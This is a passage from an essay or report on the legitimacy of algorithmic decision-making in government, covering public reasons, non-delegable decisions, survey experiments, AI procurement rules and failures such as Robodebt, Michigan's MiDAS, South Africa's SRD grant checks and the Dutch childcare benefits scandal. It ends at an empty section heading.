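A properly authorised agency may still owe people reasons for its decisions. The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that citizens need to be able to see that the state treats them as equals, because people disagree about justice and tend to misjudge each other's interests. Some political theorists apply this idea to agencies, which they say must serve the legislature's goals, decide for reasons that connect those goals to the facts of the case, and make those reasons available to the person affected. They call this requirement publicity. It differs from transparency, since an agency could publish all of its model's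 code without giving Imane a reason she could understand and dispute.

Learned systems might fail this requirement because of the kind of reasons they give. The police can fine a driver because a camera measured her speed, but not because she owns a sports car and owners of sports cars often speed, even if she was speeding. A risk score resembles the argument about sports cars because it relies on what similar people did.

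The reasons for an algorithmic decision may also be impossible to discover. A neural network stores what it has learned as numbers that mean nothing to a reader, and researchers cannot fully explain why some of these networks work as well as they do. The vendor may also keep the details secret. These obstacles compound each other, because a lawyer who forces the vendor to disclose the model may then find nobody who can interpret it.

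The argument is weaker when a machine takes over a step that nobody explained before. Police officers who match a driver's face to a licence photo cannot say much about how they did it, so software that does the same thing is no worse. What happens after software flags someone also matters. If an investigator finds undeclared income in a recipient's bank statements, the agency can give her a proper reason for reducing her benefit, though it cannot explain very well why it investigated her and not her neighbour.

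These theorists ultimately accept a more permissive rule. An agency may use a system it cannot explain if it gives public reasons for introducing the system and people can appeal to a body that does not use such a system. This is workable only if the appeal body examines the facts itself. Otherwise, a claimant would learn why the agency introduced the system but not why she lost her benefit.

Other philosophers doubt that citizens must be able to tell whether a government is legitimate. Its right to rule may depend on facts that ordinary citizens cannot check. If so, an opaque system gives people less reason to trust the agency using it, but does not prove that the agency lacks authority.

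### Decisions that officials may not delegate

In *The Non-Delegable Core* (2025), the researcher Zeynep Engin and the statistician David Hand argue that democratic legitimacy requires people to keep authority over some governing functions, however capable AI becomes. They also describe an "Accountability-Capability Paradox," in which the more a system surpasses human abilities, the less people can meaningfully oversee it.

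In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) define this core as decisions that determine fundamental rights, use coercive power, have irreversible consequences, or need moral judgement that nobody can fully specify in advance. They say that a human being must be present in the act of making these decisions, and that others must be able to sanction or remove that person.

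Engin and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people write the rules for algorithms, so people make the decisions. They reply that the cases at issue are the ones no rule foresees. The second is that one AI system could check another. They answer that this lengthens the chain without bringing it to a person who can bear responsibility. The third, from writers such as Coglianese and Lehr, is that algorithms can be more consistent than officials and easier to inspect. Engin and colleagues concede this, but say that it improves the decisions without giving anyone the duty to answer for them.

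The main problem is that Engin and colleagues make the core too large, since any one of the four features is enough to place a decision in it. Traffic fines and tax bills based on Denmark's automated property valuations would fall within it because they are coercive, but few people would call them illegitimate just because no official looked at them. Engin and colleagues leave the exact boundary in fields such as welfare and immigration for others to work out.

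Accountability also probably does not always require someone to be present. A British minister answers to Parliament for thousands of decisions that she never sees. She could presumably answer for an automatic fine too, if she had approved the rule and the rule covered the case. The reply about unforeseen cases does not apply here, because fining someone for filing a tax return late requires almost no judgement. The need for judgement therefore seems to be the most important of the four features, and the others mainly show how bad a wrong judgement would be. If the line is drawn on this basis, an agency could automate the late-filing fine but not the decision to take a child from her parents.

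Agencies can also redesign a decision so that less of it falls inside the core. An agency could wait before stopping a benefit, as Coglianese and Lehr suggest, which would make mistakes easier to reverse. It could also let a system approve straightforward claims and send every possible refusal to an official.

The right place to draw the line may also change as people use a system. Engin and Hand (2025), in *Towards Adaptive Categories*, suggest measuring by degree how much authority a system has, how independently it works and who is accountable for it. Regulators would set thresholds on these scales and adjust them as evidence comes in, much as lenders change the credit score they require when the economy changes. In one of their examples, a system at first helps dispatchers decide where to send emergency services. As the city expands its use, the system does more in real time, and responsibility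 spreads among dispatchers, developers and city managers. A regulator who classified the system only at the start would miss this change.

Adjustable thresholds are hard to reconcile with a core that is supposed to hold regardless of what AI can do. One way to combine them is to let the need for judgement determine which decisions a person must make, and to use the scales to check whether a person is still making them. Whoever set the thresholds would need the authority to do so.

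Engin and colleagues add that harm can come from a pattern that no single decision reveals. The housing-benefit agency that investigated northerners at twice the rate of southerners is an example. Each investigation might look reasonable, and an official present for all of them could still fail to notice the disparity. Engin and colleagues call for continuous monitoring by an institution with the power to correct such patterns.

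### What the public thinks

Stone and Mittelstadt are as wary of public approval as of good results. Many people admired Volkswagen and Enron until their misconduct came to light. Automated systems may be especially hard for the public to judge, because computers seem objective, companies keep the systems' workings secret, and people stop questioning things they deal with every day. Approval is still useful to know about, because agencies need people's cooperation and campaigners can use public anger to get a bad system changed.

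The evidence on approval comes largely from experiments in which people read short descriptions of decisions. Starke and Lünich, in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, surveyed 572 members of a German-language online panel in April 2019. Everyone saw the same European Union budget. At random, they read that politicians had decided it, that an AI system had decided it alone, or that politicians had passed a budget suggested by the system. They then rated the process and the result on five-point scales. The table shows how the ratings differed from those for politicians alone:

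| | Politicians with AI suggestions | AI alone | Effect size (r), AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens could take part | −0.26 | −0.49 | 0.25 |
| The process was fair and appropriate | No clear difference | −0.35 | 0.15 |
| The budget would achieve its goals | No clear difference | −0.22 | 0.11 |
| I accept the decision | No clear difference | −0.35 | 0.15 |

People liked the same budget less when they thought a machine had made it, but the effects were small. The decision-maker explained about 6 per cent of the variation (r²) in ratings of whether citizens could take part, and 1 or 2 per cent in the other ratings. Politicians also did poorly, scoring 1.9 out of 5 on whether citizens could take part. The panel was not representative, and the survey took place before most people had used a language model.

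Waldman and Martin, in *Governing algorithmic decisions*, studied decisions closer to those of a welfare office. They recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. One group of 294 rated decisions by a computer program, and another of 305 rated decisions by people. Each participant read 30 short scenarios about potholes, school funding, police patrols, health services or parole, and rated the legitimacy of each decision on a scale from −100 to +100. The researchers randomly varied details such as the error rate and the source of the data.

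Participants rated automated decisions about health and parole roughly 13 points lower than those about potholes. Each additional ten percentage points of errors lowered ratings of the program by about 11 points and ratings of human decision-makers by about 15. Ratings averaged +9 for programs with a human overseer, −4 for programs that had no overseer but that the agency told citizens about, and −26 for programs with neither. Decisions by people averaged −9, but those scenarios did not mention any oversight, so they are not fully comparable with supervised programs.

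The scenarios described oversight in one sentence, which said that the organisation had hired a professional to oversee the decision. Participants did not learn whether this person could change anything. Compared with no oversight or notice, the sentence still raised ratings by 34 points, slightly more than cutting the error rate from 40 per cent to 10 per cent would have. An agency that cared only about approval could hire an overseer with no real power and leave its error rate unchanged.

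*Legit or Not?* (Sanchez Velez, 2025), a master's thesis at Leiden University, reports a smaller and more recent experiment with similar results. In it, 164 people read scenarios about algorithms in Dutch local government. They considered the algorithms less legitimate for complex tasks and when no human was involved. Each of the four versions of the scenario would have had only about 40 readers, so the study is better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size.

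Together, the three studies suggest that people prefer to have a human involved, at least when the decision is important. This is useful to an agency that wants to avoid a public outcry, but the studies can't show that human involvement makes an agency's decisions better. They also can't replace democratic authorisation, because a few hundred people's ratings of imaginary cases don't give an agency authority.

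Even a perfect survey of all housing-benefit recipients would give little weight to the people who matter most, those wrongly flagged. The agency wrongly flags fewer than one recipient in ten, even at the low threshold, so most answers would come from people the system had left alone, and people tend to think an algorithm is fairer when it decides in their favour.

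## Whether to buy a learned system as a product or examine it as a policy

A legislature can authorise an agency to score benefit recipients, but a vendor often builds the scoring system. Senator Gary Peters said in 2023 that US federal agencies had bought more than half of their AI tools from commercial vendors. The share is probably higher in state and local government, according to *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025). Agencies buy these tools through the same procurement process they use for pencils and school buses. Purchasing officials want to know whether a product works, what it costs and whether the bidding was fair. An official proposing a new policy would also have to explain what it is for and whom it might harm.

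### The case for buying

The main federal guidance on buying AI is memorandum M-25-22 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). OMB has since added rules for language models but has not replaced the memorandum. In it, OMB says it expects competition to get agencies better systems at lower cost, and tells them to look for companies that have never sold to the government.

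Vendors may also know more than their customers. A company that has developed fraud scores for twenty cities has seen mistakes that would be new to a single city. Idaho built its own tool for setting care budgets, and a court found it unconstitutional.

Buying is usually faster too. In a 1994 law, Congress told federal agencies to prefer commercial products where practicable. Senators expected proven products to save research, waiting time and "expensive product testing," according to a Senate report from that year quoted in *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* (2018), a Federal Circuit ruling on an Army software contract. The same law tells agencies to describe their needs as functions or performance where they can, which leaves the vendor to decide how to meet them.

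One argument for treating a learned system as a product is that a buyer can test it without studying how it works. Suppose a housing-benefit agency has 2,000 claims that it picked at random and fully investigated, and 100 of them were overpaid. It runs two vendors' systems on these claims. Both find 80 of the overpayments, but the first wrongly flags 190 people and the second 120. The agency can choose the second without knowing anything about its formula. It can also count the false flags separately for the north and the south.

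A test like this can reveal more than reading the code would. Epic's code would not have shown anyone that its sepsis tool would do worse in real hospitals than the company claimed. OMB requires agencies that run their own evaluations to use data that the vendor can't see and that resemble the data in actual use as closely as possible. It also encourages them to require that vendors meet performance standards before releasing a new version, or go back to the old one. An agency could add a warranty that the error rate will stay below some figure.

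But the agency has to define good performance before it can test for it. In this example, it had already chosen to look for overpayments and to count false flags. If it had just asked for "a fraud detection solution", the vendors would have made those choices. A warranty is also limited, because it compensates only the buyer. If Arkansas had had one, the department might have got its money back, but Ethel Jacobs would still have lost 11 hours of care a week.

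### When a purchase makes policy

In *Procurement as Policy*, Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) argue that agencies make policy when they buy learned systems, usually without noticing. The vendor has already chosen what the system predicts, what data it is trained on and how it balances different kinds of error. US law largely exempts contracting from the procedures for making policy, such as public participation and reasoned explanation. Generally only a losing bidder can challenge a purchase, so the people the system will score have no say in the purchase.

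Their main example is State v. Loomis, a case about the COMPAS risk score. A Wisconsin judge sent Eric Loomis to prison after considering his score, among other things. Loomis objected that the vendor's secrecy kept him from challenging the score, and that the software took his gender into account, which Wisconsin judges may not do in sentencing. The state replied that the software assessed men and women in the same way, then compared each offender with a "norming" group of the same gender. The vendor's guide listed eight comparison groups, such as men in jail and women on probation, but did not mention norming.

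It matters a great deal how a score takes account of gender. Suppose four in five people with a certain criminal record are men, and that 45 per cent of the men and 30 per cent of the women with that record reoffend. Because women generally reoffend less, the same record puts a man just above 70 per cent of male defendants and a woman just above 90 per cent of female defendants. A vendor could use these facts in several ways:

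| How the software treats gender | Man's result | Woman's result |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 42% risk | 42% risk |
| Uses it to predict | 45% risk | 30% risk |
| Ranks people within their own gender | 8 out of 10 | 10 out of 10 |

If the software ignores gender, it overstates the woman's risk by 12 percentage points. If it uses gender to predict, a man with the same record gets a higher score than she does because he is a man. Ranking within each gender gives her the higher score, although she is less likely to reoffend, and a judge who did not know about the ranking would probably misread the score. Using gender to predict would do best on a test of accuracy, but it also most plainly treats gender as a factor in sentencing.

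Mulligan and Bamberger report that the courts never established how COMPAS accounted for gender. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence anyway in 2016. It accepted that using gender made the score more accurate, and required written warnings about the software's limits, including the vendor's secrecy. When Loomis turned to the US Supreme Court, the federal government's lawyers conceded that the use of gender raised "a serious constitutional question." They advised the court not to hear the case, partly because it was unclear how COMPAS accounted for gender. The court declined to hear it, so the uncertainty helped to protect the score from review.

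Mulligan and Bamberger found no evidence, in the court record or elsewhere, that Wisconsin had deliberated about this. They conclude that the state left the decision to the vendor. Officials may have discussed it without keeping a record, but then nobody outside could tell what they had decided or why.

Other agencies had similar gaps. Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, whose study Mulligan and Bamberger cite, requested records about six programs from 42 agencies in 23 states. Only Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, supplied its algorithm and a substantial account of how it was developed. Most agencies had no record of what problem the model was meant to solve or how they would measure success. The response rate alone is weaker evidence of such gaps, because some agencies may have had documents they were allowed to withhold. Most of the sixteen courts asked about a risk tool, for instance, claimed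 to be exempt from disclosure.

### Political visibility and contestable design

Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to treat some design choices as policy decisions. American courts can strike down an agency's action as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency did not reason properly about it. Mulligan and Bamberger would apply this standard to choices that limit an agency's future discretion and to value-laden choices about how to carry out a law. Judge Griffen did something similar in Arkansas when he barred the care algorithm until the department adopted it through proper rulemaking.

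An agency would first need people who understand the system. Mulligan and Bamberger suggest a central team of experts, modelled partly on the now-closed 18F. The agency would then have to give its choices "political visibility", meaning that the public and elected representatives can see that it is making a value judgement and can argue about it. Publishing source code would not achieve this, but an impact assessment might if it showed in ordinary language how many more innocent people a lower threshold would flag.

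They also propose contestable design, which continues this scrutiny after the purchase. The software should expose the values built into it and prompt officials to question them while they work. In Loomis's case, a contestable version of COMPAS might have shown the judge which group Loomis was being compared with, and how his score would change if he were compared with all defendants. The judge could then have asked whether the comparison was lawful. Contestable design works only if officials have the time and authority to act on what the software shows them.

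These proposals would be expensive if an agency applied them to everything it bought. They also require the vendor's cooperation, which smaller buyers can't count on.

### How American cities buy AI

Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Each interview lasted 60 to 90 minutes and included a walkthrough of an example purchase. The researchers also read the cities' procurement handbooks, AI policies and contract templates where they could get them. All seven cities already used AI they had bought, and five could not build their own.

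Employees said that AI had to go through the same purchasing process as everything else. The most important gap in that process concerns price. Staff can acquire a tool below a certain cost without the formal checks required for larger purchases, and free tools can avoid those checks too. This makes sense for pencils, because a city can't lose much money on a cheap purchase, but a free chatbot that gives wrong answers about eviction can do a lot of harm.

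Some cities had begun to add questions about AI, including ethical criteria, to their purchasing procedures. The people who handle these questions seem to be mostly technologists. Of the 19 interviewees, 16 worked in information technology or innovation departments, among them privacy officers and a vendor manager. None worked in a department that runs a benefit programme. The researchers sought people in technology and purchasing roles, so caseworkers may still be consulted, but the sample suggests that the usual reviewer is better placed to judge a system's security than whether it looks for the right kind of overpayment.

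City employees also said they lacked the leverage to get what they wanted from vendors, and Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities need help to ask more of them. The researchers also found that vendors know much more about their products than cities do, and that it was unclear who should look after a system once a city had bought it. A city of 150,000 can refuse to buy, but it can rarely make a large company rewrite its contract. Cities have tried to fix this by working together in the Government AI Coalition, which formed during the study.

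The sample leans towards large cities, and the researchers found participants through personal contacts. Smaller places have fewer specialists and less money, so they may well be in a weaker position than the seven in the sample.

### Whether commercial terms leave enough on record

The US government is a far larger customer, but James Goodwin and Arvind Salem argue in *FAR from the APA* (2026) that its own purchasing rules weaken it as a buyer. They describe a conflict between the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs purchases, and the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which governs how agencies make rules. The APA bars an agency from basing a rule on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider. Goodwin and Salem say an agency using a commercial model can't tell whether the model relied on such factors unless the agency knows how the developer trained it.

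Their example is SweetREX, a tool that the Department of Housing and Urban Development used to review more than a thousand sections of its regulations. It runs mainly on Google's Gemini, so the department probably doesn't fully know how the underlying model was trained. Agencies usually buy commercial AI under Part 12 of the FAR, which treats the government as just another customer. An agency can ask for more than other customers get, such as details of the training data or audit logs, but the vendor can refuse. Goodwin and Salem would instead use Part 15, a slower procedure in which the agency negotiates its own terms. They accept that this would be excessive for routine goods.

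An agency should decide which documents it needs from a developer before it signs a contract, because it loses most of its bargaining power afterwards. But if a model recommended deleting a housing rule, even a complete list of the websites in its training data wouldn't show the agency which of them had influenced the recommendation. To find out whether the model treats tenants' and landlords' interests differently, the agency would do better to give it pairs of similar rules and compare the answers. Courts would also judge the reasons the agency gave for its rule, and no court has yet held that these must include the training history of a model that helped.

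Their claim that new terms cannot work on top of commercial purchasing is also harder to maintain now. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's central purchasing, issued a contract clause for language models that took effect on October 19, 2026. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) explains that, where the clause applies, it overrides conflicting vendor terms, including those a user accepts by clicking. K. Sophie Will's FedScoop article *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) reports that the government may also run its own automated tests and suspend use at any time. So the government can get special terms for a commercial product if it insists. But these terms do not provide the full training record that Goodwin and Salem want, and they cover only language models, so they would not apply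 to a fraud score like Rotterdam's.

### The order to buy neutral models

In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion ("DEI") as an example of an ideological dogma (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

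The order is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model is an ordinary product, since buyers don't require a printer to be nonpartisan. The government is acting on the view that developers can build values into a model and that a buyer should care which ones.

OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) turns the order into purchasing requirements. An agency must at least request the vendor's rules on acceptable use, a summary document about the model, system or data, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that break the principles. If the agency needs more information, it can ask about the hidden instructions the developer gives the model, the filters on its output and the results of tests for bias. Many of these are the embedded policy choices that Mulligan and Bamberger want agencies to examine. Merve Hickok (2026) criticises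 OMB for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for giving existing contracts little scrutiny.

Neutrality is hard to measure, even if a supporter of the product view could call it just another specification, like battery life. Suppose an official uses a model to summarise 1,000 public comments on a housing rule, and 900 of them are copies of one letter from a tenants' group. The model's output could be a summary stating that most commenters support the tenants, or one giving each distinct argument equal space. Both summaries would be accurate and neither would be obviously partisan, but they would leave the official with different impressions, and an instruction to be neutral doesn't settle which is right.

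GSA ran into this problem when it drafted its clause. Early versions repeated the order's principles, and companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the draft (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The final version mostly drops those principles and instead requires "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity, but the government keeps the right to test for "unsolicited ideological content." Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in procurement law, said the changes showed how unworkable the requirement was (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she did not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final clause left less room for political misuse than the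 drafts, though an official could still use it to pressure a vendor.

GSA had taken two rounds of public comment and changed the text in response. This is roughly the kind of public argument that Mulligan and Bamberger want, and it took place within procurement. However, it dealt with the general terms for a class of products, not with how any one system would affect the people it was used on.

### Sorting tools from policies

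A middle position would have agencies examine a system as a policy only if it contains a choice that reasonable people could disagree about and that could change what somebody gets from the agency or what the agency does to her. Under this test, an agency could buy a tool for transcribing staff meetings in the ordinary way, but it would examine the housing-benefit score as a policy. Examining every system that contains any policy choice would be less practical, because it would leave very little to ordinary purchasing. Even a spam filter reflects a judgment about how many genuine emails an office can tolerate losing.

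The same tool can be bought as a product for one use but need examination as a policy for another. If the transcription tool moves from staff meetings to asylum interviews, its mistakes with certain accents may make an applicant seem inconsistent. Johnson and colleagues cite earlier research showing that government workers use general tools such as ChatGPT in child welfare cases. An agency that classifies a tool only when it buys it will miss such uses.

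Federal rules already sort AI in two ways, by product and by use. OMB exempts common commercial products, such as a word processor that suggests text, if they are widely available and have substantial uses apart from AI. Because that exemption depends mainly on the product, it could cover a word processor that drafts refusal letters. GSA's clause, by contrast, applies to document tools with a language model as a material feature. Under the second method, an agency must initially judge, before buying, whether a system is likely to have "high-impact" uses, which require extra safeguards. Sorting by use is much closer to the middle position.

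This approach is weak because the agency makes this judgement about itself and has reasons to prefer the easier answer. In August 2026, the Office of Personnel Management advised that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the category needing more scrutiny, according to Alder (2026), in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*. Applicants whom such a tool ranks low might think it needs that scrutiny. The rules also allow waivers for high-impact uses when an agency can justify them, according to the National Law Review. The Department of Homeland Security has gone further by letting its chief AI officer waive any requirement in its AI directive, even a ban on a particular use, as Wilkinson (2026) reports in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*.

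Someone outside the agency buying the system should therefore be able to check the classification. The agency knows its own work best, so it could decide first, but it should publish its decision and reasons and reconsider them whenever the use changes. An auditor or inspector general could reclassify the system. If the agency hadn't classified a tool that affects individual cases, the tool would count as a policy by default. For small cities, a state office or a group of cities could examine a shared product once. Each city would still have to choose its own threshold, because its residents may want a different balance between missed overpayments and false flags.

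### What the contract has to secure

An agency can't examine a system as a policy if its contract does not let it. The federal terms cover much of what it would need, but they leave gaps:

| What the agency needs | What federal terms provide | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Access for testing | The vendor must give the agency access and time to test, or do the testing under close supervision | The agency needs reliable cases of its own to test on |
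| A description of the data and design | Enough information for an impact assessment of high-impact uses; usually a summary document for language models | The vendor may withhold details as trade secrets |
| Notice of changes | For language models under GSA's clause, the vendor must report changes that materially worsen bias, safeguards or performance within seven days | A change that moves the threshold may not count as worse |
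| Audit | A description of the vendor's testing, which the agency may share internally | No general right for the public to see the results |
| A way out | Portable data and models, and help with the move to another vendor | Under GSA's clause, the vendor's liability for shutdown costs is capped at 25 per cent of the order |

The agency's ability to test a changed model matters more than the deadline for notice. If the seven days are counted from the date of the change, an agency may use an altered model for a week before being told. The blogger Law Zava (2026) points out in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that GSA's clause pairs notice of a change with access to the successor model, so that the buyer can do its own tests. The housing-benefit agency could then run its 2,000 investigated claims through the new version and see whether it flags different people. Contracts for fraud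 scores need the same term, because retraining can change who gets flagged as much as a new model can.

Trade secrecy is the hardest of these problems to solve through negotiation. OMB advises agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as a model's weights, the numbers set during training. A June 2026 draft of GSA's clause also exempted trade secrets from the vendor's duty to supply documents, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Vendors have reason to protect the weights, since a competitor could use them to copy the model. But an agency rarely needs the weights to examine the policy. It needs to know what the system predicts, which facts it uses, whose records it was trained on and how often it is wrong about different groups of people. For example, Wisconsin could have learned how COMPAS treated gender from a short,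 accurate description.

The vendor could give some of this to the agency in confidence, but that would not have helped Loomis, who needed it to challenge his own score. An agency should therefore settle before it buys which facts it may disclose to the people affected. If a vendor refuses, the agency would be unable to defend its decisions properly and should look elsewhere. England's Court of Appeal held in Bridges (2020) that a vendor's commercial secrecy did not release a police force from its own duty to check for bias.

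Finally, these rights are of little use to an agency that can't leave its vendor. Idaho had to start again on its replacement tool when the publisher withdrew. An agency can drop a vendor more easily if it keeps its own test cases, a usable copy of its data and staff who can still decide a claim without the software. An agency that has dismissed those staff will probably accept the next version of the model, whatever its tests show.

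## What the record of automated government decisions shows

Four scandals recur in debates about automated government: Robodebt in Australia, false findings of unemployment fraud in Michigan, the Social Relief of Distress grant in South Africa and the childcare benefits affair in the Netherlands. Only the Dutch agency clearly used machine learning, and its model was one part of a larger failure. In the other three cases, the harm seems to have come from rules that people wrote. Officials in all four cases had reason to know that something was wrong. The scandals are therefore stronger evidence of bad administration than of problems with machine learning. There is less evidence on machine-learning systems, but it includes a careful pilot in Amsterdam that failed and a border-testing system in Greece that worked.

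### Rules that officials could have checked by hand

Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services used Robodebt to look for overpaid welfare benefits going back to the 2010–11 financial year. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered longer periods. The department spread the tax office's figure evenly over the fortnights, a method called income averaging, and compared the result with what the person had reported.

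Suppose a woman worked for half the year and earned $26,000, or $2,000 a fortnight. She then lost her job, claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights and correctly reported that she had no income. Averaging spreads her earnings over the year's 26 fortnights, at $1,000 each, so she seems to have hidden $13,000 while on benefits. To clear herself, she might have to find payslips from years earlier. Averaging is accurate only for people with steady earnings, which many people who claim benefits for part of a year do not have.

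The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, found that averaging as the department used it was neither accurate nor lawful. The flaw could have been found by working through the calculation by hand. The scheme did not learn from data. The commission described "a system of business rules" that was "extremely rigid", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

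According to Schneider, in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, the report describes a scheme that people knew from the start was inconsistent with social security law. The inquiry also heard that bureaucrats ignored advice about the scheme's legality (The New Daily, 2023). The recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) suggest how such warnings were missed. They call for departments to finish draft legal advice within three months or record why they did not, and to bring important tribunal decisions to the attention of senior officials.

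Estimates of how many people Robodebt affected differ because they measure different things. The New Daily reports that the government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people. Mortgage Business reports $1.73 billion in unlawful debts, including those never paid, raised against more than 400,000 people. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims.

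The Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019. The government settled a class action for $1.2 billion in 2020 and reduced to zero all debts based on averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026), whose findings are not criminal convictions, later investigated six people the inquiry had referred to it, examining only specific events in 2015, 2017 and 2018. According to BTW Media, it found serious corrupt conduct by two former officials and no corrupt conduct by the other four.

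Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency made a similar mistake with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, which also appears to have been a coded-rule system. When a claimant's records did not match, MiDAS sent her a questionnaire, and it could treat a missing answer as fraud. From October 2013 it made fraud findings automatically and also searched claims from the previous six years, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. Bridge Michigan reported that the state later acknowledged that no human had checked the computer's findings.

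Michigan's automated unemployment claims system flagged 53,633 cases of fraud by mid-2015. The state reviewed some of them and found that 93 per cent were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The error rate across all 53,633 cases may differ. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports a similar result from the state auditor, who found that only 8 per cent of fraud findings survived an appeal. People who appeal probably have better cases than those who do not, but the auditor also found that the agency had not notified people properly, so many innocent people may have missed the deadline to appeal.

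According to Gongwer, Michigan's automated unemployment insurance system wrongly found that 37,000 people had committed fraud, and 1,100 of them filed for bankruptcy, though some may have done so for other reasons. When announcing a settlement, the Michigan Attorney General (2022) said the state had seized people's wages and tax refunds without due process. A court approved the settlement in January 2024. It gave $20 million to about 3,000 people, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). Many others could get refunds under an earlier agreement.

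A Michigan legislator complained that the state auditor had identified the false fraud findings more than a year before the governor's administration reassigned the agency's director, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *'No remedy' for unemployed falsely accused by Michigan's fraud system*.

### Errors that saved the government money

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults who could not support themselves. It now pays R370 a month. Applicants had to apply online, and the South African Social Security Agency checked them against government databases and their bank records. The agency rejected anyone whose account received more than R624 in a month, even if the money was a loan or belonged to a relative who had no account.

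In January 2025, the Gauteng High Court declared both checks unconstitutional in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025). The parties agreed that the databases were unreliable, because people stayed on them long after leaving a job or a student aid scheme. The agency had described the bank check as a blunt instrument in its reports. Applicants could not correct errors from either check on appeal, because the regulations barred them from submitting new evidence.

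The people who brought the case cited a 2021 report by a South African research unit and a team from the National Treasury. The report estimated, partly from discussions with officials, that checks based on old employment data wrongly rejected about 35 per cent of eligible applicants, or 4.5 million of 13 million.

The judgment also reports a fall in approvals in April 2022, when new regulations made the grant online-only, lowered the income limit and made the bank check decisive. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million within a month, while applications fell from 15.8 million to 8.1 million. The agency approved about 69 per cent of applications in both months, so almost all of the fall came from people who did not apply, whom an audit of the vetting software alone would have missed. They may have had no smartphone or known that the income limit was lower.

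The Treasury argued that no other method could show people's income as reliably, and that a grant on this scale needed protection from fraud. The judge agreed that safeguards were necessary. But the government accepted that as many as 18.3 million people might be eligible, and the judge found that it had budgeted for only 10.5 million. He concluded that the government was using the checks to save money by keeping eligible people out.

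If he was right, the wrong rejections were a policy choice built into the system, and better software would not have removed the reason for that choice. Robodebt also began as a budget measure. An agency has less incentive to look for errors that help it meet its budget.

The government appealed, telling the Supreme Court of Appeal that complying with the High Court's ruling could cost up to R139 billion a year (allAfrica, *South Africa*). That figure is for expanding the grant as the High Court ordered, so it is not an estimate of what accurate checks would cost. The judges heard the case on 25 August 2026 and had not ruled by 25 November (Damons, 2026, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*). About 8 million people receive the grant. The government is waiting for the appeal ruling before it finalises a permanent replacement.

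In Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley draws a lesson about AI from the case. He says that automated decisions are not inherently unlawful, but that governments must monitor them. This is sensible advice for any automated system, but applying a R624 limit is a simple check that doesn't require machine learning.

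### The Dutch model and what officials did with it

The Dutch tax authority used a machine-learning model to score applications for childcare benefits by how likely they were to be incorrect, and officials then examined the ones with the highest scores. According to the University of Antwerp, the model learned from known cases of fraud and non-fraud. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) calls it a self-learning algorithm, meaning it could change how it worked over time without anyone programming the change.

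The Dutch tax authority's algorithm used whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as one factor in its risk scores. Amnesty found that non-citizens got higher scores as a result, according to Dutch News' *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021). The tax authority should also have deleted its records of dual nationality in January 2014, but it still had them for about 1.4 million people in May 2018, according to the Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Methods used by Dutch Tax Administration unlawful and discriminatory*.

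The Dutch tax authority wrongly labelled more than 20,000 parents as fraudsters, according to the AI Incident Database. It penalised families on suspicion alone and left many with enormous debts. More than a thousand children went into foster care. The government resigned in January 2021, and the data protection regulator fined the tax authority €3.7 million the following year. In 2023 the same regulator began monitoring the use of algorithms more generally, according to Dutch News' *‘Dangerous’ algorithms to be monitored by data protection watchdog* (2023).

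Amnesty International's *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), a set of questions and answers about its report, describes the model as a small but important part of the scandal. This seems right. The model influenced whom officials examined, and so which families were exposed to the tax authority's harsh treatment. If officials had responded to a high score by phoning to ask for a missing receipt, the same biased model would still have led to discrimination, but it would have annoyed many immigrants without ruining them. If officials had picked families by hand but treated them just as harshly, other families would have suffered instead.

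### A careful pilot that failed

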